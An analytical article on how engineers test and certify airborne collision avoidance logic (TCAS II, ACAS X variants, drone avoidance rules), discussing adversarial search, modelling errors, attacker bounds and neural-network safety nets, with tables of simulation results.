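During development, a search gives engineers specific encounters to explain. Zou and colleagues propose that developers of optimised logic examine each failure and decide whether it was avoidable. If it was, they revise the model the computer used to build the table. If a long search finds no failures, they can move on to the more demanding simulations that estimate failure rates.

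Developers can also use search to check a new version against the old one. Lee and colleagues' differential search compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II, but the same method could compare two versions of either system. If the new version fails to resolve an encounter that the old one resolves, the failure may be a side effect of the change. Developers would still need large sets of random encounters to show which version is safer overall.

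The encounters can also help the standards committees. A pilot on a committee has little experience to judge a risk ratio by, but can judge whether a crew would have followed three changes of advice in 40 seconds. The committee may decide the failure is acceptable because preventing it would require too many extra alerts. If it records its reasons, later engineers can reconsider the decision when traffic or equipment changes.

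### Four objections

Many of the failures are very unlikely, but whether a regulator can reasonably ignore them depends on the amount of traffic and the present level of safety. Jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year, so a fault that caused one collision per billion flight hours would cause one about every 13 years. The present rate is about one collision per 650 million hours, so that fault alone would raise it by about 65 per cent.

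An adversarial search cannot measure how common a fault is. The developers have to work out how often traffic produces encounters like the ones the search found, as EUROCONTROL's analysts did for the late-reversal fault in TCAS II.

Another objection is that the simulator may be wrong. Optimisation adds to the problem, because any simulator error that makes collisions easier also raises the search's score. Pilot behaviour is an obvious source of error. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite TCAS monitoring data from the Boston area in which only 13 per cent of pilot responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. In another 63 per cent, pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent they manoeuvred in the opposite direction, in some cases probably because they could see the other aircraft.

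However, engineers can check an individual failure by replaying it with different pilot delays, in another simulator or on the actual avionics unit. If it disappears after a small, realistic change, it deserves less weight. A simulator that makes the system's task too easy is more dangerous than one that makes it too hard, because it hides failures and leaves engineers with nothing to check. Random simulation has this problem as much as search does.

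A search that finds no failures is still some evidence if the tester knows how often the method finds similar faults, though critics can say it proves nothing. Zou and colleagues accept that their method gives no statistical confidence that a system is free of faults, whereas random simulation at least supports the 3/n bound on the failure rate.

Suppose engineers think a fault is as likely to exist as not, and a search would find it 60 per cent of the time if it did, the success rate of the York team's genetic searches of ORCA-3D. One search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the fault exists from 50 to 29 per cent, and three independent ones lower it to 6 per cent. If each search would find the fault only 10 per cent of the time, the chance is still 42 per cent after three searches find nothing. Repeating the search also won't reveal faults outside its limits.

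The last objection is that repairing one failure may add alerts or create faults elsewhere. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that an attempt to correct one part of the TCAS II logic had "unanticipated ripples" in other parts. The two reversal problems that Chabert described required opposite changes to the rules, so a careless repair of one would have worsened the other.

Optimised tables have a similar difficulty. Raising the penalty for an alert slightly can change the advice in many parts of the table. After every change, the developers therefore have to repeat the large simulations, replay all the old failures, and search for new ones. If a repair prevents one very rare collision but adds thousands of needless alerts, it may be better to leave the fault unrepaired.

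### Are readable rules safer?

Engineers can read the TCAS II rules and trace an advisory to the conditions that produced it. This helped after the Überlingen collision, when Chabert's team could identify the three rules that delayed reversals and write a replacement. Kochenderfer and colleagues also point out that regulators already had experience certifying pseudocode, and that a table of numbers gives an engineer little insight into why the system made a decision.

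But people who can read a rule may still not know what it will do in combination with hundreds of others. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that by 2010 TCAS II contained heuristic rules whose justification had been lost. Its reversal fault went unnoticed through development and approval, even though the rules were readable, and analysts found it by simulating encounters.

Even simple rules can be hard to judge by reading them. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) compares two geometric rules for an Amazon delivery drone. One steers directly away from the point where the intruder will be closest. The other steers at right angles to the plane containing both aircraft's directions of travel, on the side away from the intruder. The reasoning behind the second rule is that a camera measures an intruder's direction well but its distance badly, so most of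 the error in its predicted position lies near that plane.

The team simulated 10,000 encounters with crewed aircraft, once without avoidance and once with each rule.

| | No avoidance | Away from closest point | Away from plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 980 | 81 | 34 |
| Collisions caused by the avoidance | none | 48 | 9 |
| Risk ratio | 100% | 8.27% | 3.47% |

The drone would have avoided more than half of the collisions under the more intuitive rule if it had stayed on course. An engineer could understand that rule in a few seconds and still not foresee this.

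There are also ways to inspect a table without reading it entry by entry. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, calculated the probability of an NMAC from each of the 8.7 million states in an early optimised table. They worked backwards in time, as the optimiser does, but kept the advice fixed. This took eight seconds on one processor. They estimate that random simulation would have taken 17 years, even at one minute per state. The results show where the risk of an NMAC is high under the logic, but they are only as accurate as the model of aircraft motion used to calculate them.

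Some designs combine the two approaches. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016) proposes starting with a rule that engineers already trust for a certain range of settings and letting an optimiser adjust the settings within that range. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest using an optimised logic table to guide people who write rules. Where the rules do much worse than the table in simulation, engineers would study those encounters and revise the rules. The final product would still be pseudocode that a regulator could certify in the familiar way, but development would take longer and the rules would probably perform worse than the table.

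### Is optimised logic safer because it does better on average?

ACAS Xa had fewer NMACs than TCAS II in the FAA's large comparisons, which is strong evidence in its favour. But inferring safety in service from that average depends on the models used to design and test the table.

Zou and colleagues argue that optimising the logic shifts the problem of assurance to the model. A mathematical proof can show that the table is the best possible for its model, but it is much harder to show that the model represents real encounters and that its penalties reflect what people care about. The model may have the wrong structure, for example by treating the aircraft's true position as known, or the right structure with the wrong numbers. Developers must also divide continuous quantities such as altitude into steps and interpolate between them, which adds errors.

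When the table gives bad advice, it is hard to work out which probability or penalty in the model led to it, whereas an engineer who finds a faulty rule in TCAS II can rewrite it. The York team also questions whether encounter models built almost entirely from crewed flights represent drones.

*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, warns that errors in the model could leave the finished system with vulnerabilities. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested this by deliberately making the model wrong.

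They used an early form of optimised logic, a predecessor of ACAS Xa, designed for head-on encounters in which both aircraft accelerate vertically at random. In the model, these accelerations were typically 8 feet per second squared, about a quarter of g. They then varied this figure from 0 to 15 in the simulated traffic, running a million encounters at each setting. The logic had more NMACs when the aircraft manoeuvred more than in the model, but it did better than TCAS II at every setting.

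A harder test used encounters from a model based on nine months of radar data. This model differed from the design model in both structure and parameter values. The researchers also tried robust optimisation, which considers several models at once and, at each step, assumes the one with the highest expected penalty. These models had typical accelerations of 4, 6 and 8 feet per second squared. The alert penalties are relative to a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

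| Logic | Alert penalty | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | none | 113 | 92.9% |
| Optimised for one model | 0.01 | 8.75 | 93.2% |
| Robust optimisation | 0.01 | 2.95 | 96.3% |
| Robust optimisation | 0.10 | 29.0 | 83.1% |

Optimised logic did much better than TCAS II even though its model was wrong. The figure for a single model is somewhat optimistic, because it is the lowest of several the researchers obtained with different design settings. They also write that robust optimisation could reduce alerts by 10 per cent and NMACs by a factor of ten, but in the table, the version with 10 per cent fewer alerts reduces NMACs only by a factor of about four.

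The optimised logic's advantage over TCAS II varied greatly between tests. In a million head-on encounters drawn from the model used to design the optimised logic, TCAS II had 169 NMACs and the optimised logic had 3, a factor of 56. On the radar-based model the factor was 13. Years later, the FAA compared TCAS II with a much more complete prototype and found a 20 per cent reduction, a factor of 1.25. These tests used different encounters and different versions of the logic, and the later prototype also halved the number of alerts, so modelling error may account for only part of the decline. Still, a regulator who had relied on the first result would have expected a much larger improvement than the FAA found.

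The model also includes how pilots respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that logic optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when their responses vary. They address this by including the variation in the model, as ACAS X does. This makes the logic more robust to the kinds of delay the designers modelled, but they may not have covered every unusual response.

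Averages also depend on the mix of encounters. In Callari and colleagues' drone study, hot-air balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions without avoidance, and the drone avoided all but one of those 566 under either rule. Excluding balloons raises the risk ratio from 8.27 to about 19 per cent for the rule that steers away from the closest point, and from 3.47 to about 8 per cent for the rule based on the plane. When the team halved the drone's vertical room to manoeuvre, the plane-based rule became the worse of the two, with a risk ratio of 12.7 per cent against 8.8 for the closest-point rule, because it usually chose to climb or descend.

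A new controller can improve average safety while making particular encounters more dangerous. Kochenderfer and colleagues published an encounter in which TCAS prevented a near mid-air collision and the optimised logic did not, and EUROCONTROL later found a band of altitudes where TCAS II was safer if both crews followed the advisories. Regulators therefore need results for each important kind of encounter, with enough simulations of each to detect a loss of safety.

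### Evidence from ordinary traffic and deliberate adversaries

Encounter models describe pilots who are not trying to cause a collision, but an attacker can choose a manoeuvre because it is dangerous, even if it is rare in normal traffic.

In the design model with typical accelerations of 8 feet per second squared, the intruder's acceleration is independent from one second to the next. The chance that it accelerates towards ownship's altitude at that rate or more for five seconds in a row is about one in 10,000, so logic optimised for this model gives such a path very little weight. A hostile pilot could fly it every time. Five seconds at 8 feet per second squared adds only 2,400 feet a minute of vertical speed, which is within the range of many aircraft.

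The large simulations have the same limitation. If an attacker makes no kind of encounter more than k times as common as it is in the encounter model, the failure rate under attack is at most k times the rate in ordinary traffic. The ACAS Xa prototype had about 1.74 NMACs per 10,000 encounters on the US model, so if k is 10, the rate under attack is at most 0.17 per cent. If k is 6,000, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is uninformative. An attacker who keeps repeating an encounter that normally happens once in a million times makes it a million times as common.

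The worst case can also be much worse than the typical one. In the York team's first search of its copy of ACAS Xu, the worst encounters typically ended in an NMAC in about 80 to 90 per cent of runs, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for a head-on encounter. A low average NMAC rate therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can choose the geometry of the encounter.

An attacker who obtains the ACAS X standard can also prepare by running the same kind of search as the developers, because the standard includes the working code. Smith and colleagues ran such a search with false intruders. Tests on ordinary traffic would not have shown how often their false tracks could trigger an RA, because the encounter models contain only real aircraft.

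If a regulator wants evidence about deliberate attacks, the requirement has to state what the attacker can control and what the system must still achieve. Developers can then search for failures within those limits, or try to prove that a safe response always exists, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for an intruder with limited acceleration. The limits must be justified separately, because radar records contain few if any attacks from which to estimate them.

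### Certifying neural networks with a safety net

ACAS X tables are large, so some researchers have tried to replace them with small neural networks. This makes inspection harder, because a network can give different outputs from the table for inputs that nobody has tested.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, propose a way to certify such a network. They compare the network's advice with the table's at every point on the table's grid. Wherever the two differ, they store the point and the correct advice in a list called a safety net. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point. It gives the stored advice if that point is in the list and uses the network otherwise.

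The team tested the method on HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
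| Size of the list of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks alone would choose the wrong advisory at about 7,500 grid points for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. With the exceptions added, the combined system matches the table at every grid point. On a desktop processor, it chooses an advisory in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the aircraft needs a new one only once a second.

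In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to show how well a network will perform on inputs outside its training data and to verify the network against its requirements. Christensen and colleagues argue that their method meets these objectives because they have tested every input on the grid. Testing the whole grid gives a much stronger guarantee than a high score on a test sample. A less accurate network would need a longer list of exceptions but, with that list, would be just as correct.

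The memory saving is less convincing. The team compares its results with the 4 GiB or more that an embedded ACAS X table would need, but that table covers a far larger system. HCAS and VCAS need only one advisory per grid point, which fits in one byte. A plain list of these would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the networks and exceptions together. The team estimates that more efficient storage could reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, but the plain list could also be compressed. The method may save more on a full-scale table, which the study did not test. The team estimates that each part of a complete ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS.

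The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced, so rounding to the nearest value can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 20,000 feet, that moves the intruder about 1,600 feet sideways. The original table interpolates between neighbouring points instead, so the two systems can give different advice for the same encounter even though they agree at every grid point.

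Agreement with the table does not show that the table's advice is good. If the model behind the table is wrong, the safety net reproduces the error exactly. The study checked individual pieces of advice and did not simulate complete encounters. A differential search could simulate the same encounters with the original table and with the compressed system, and look for cases where rounding alone turns a safe pass into an NMAC.
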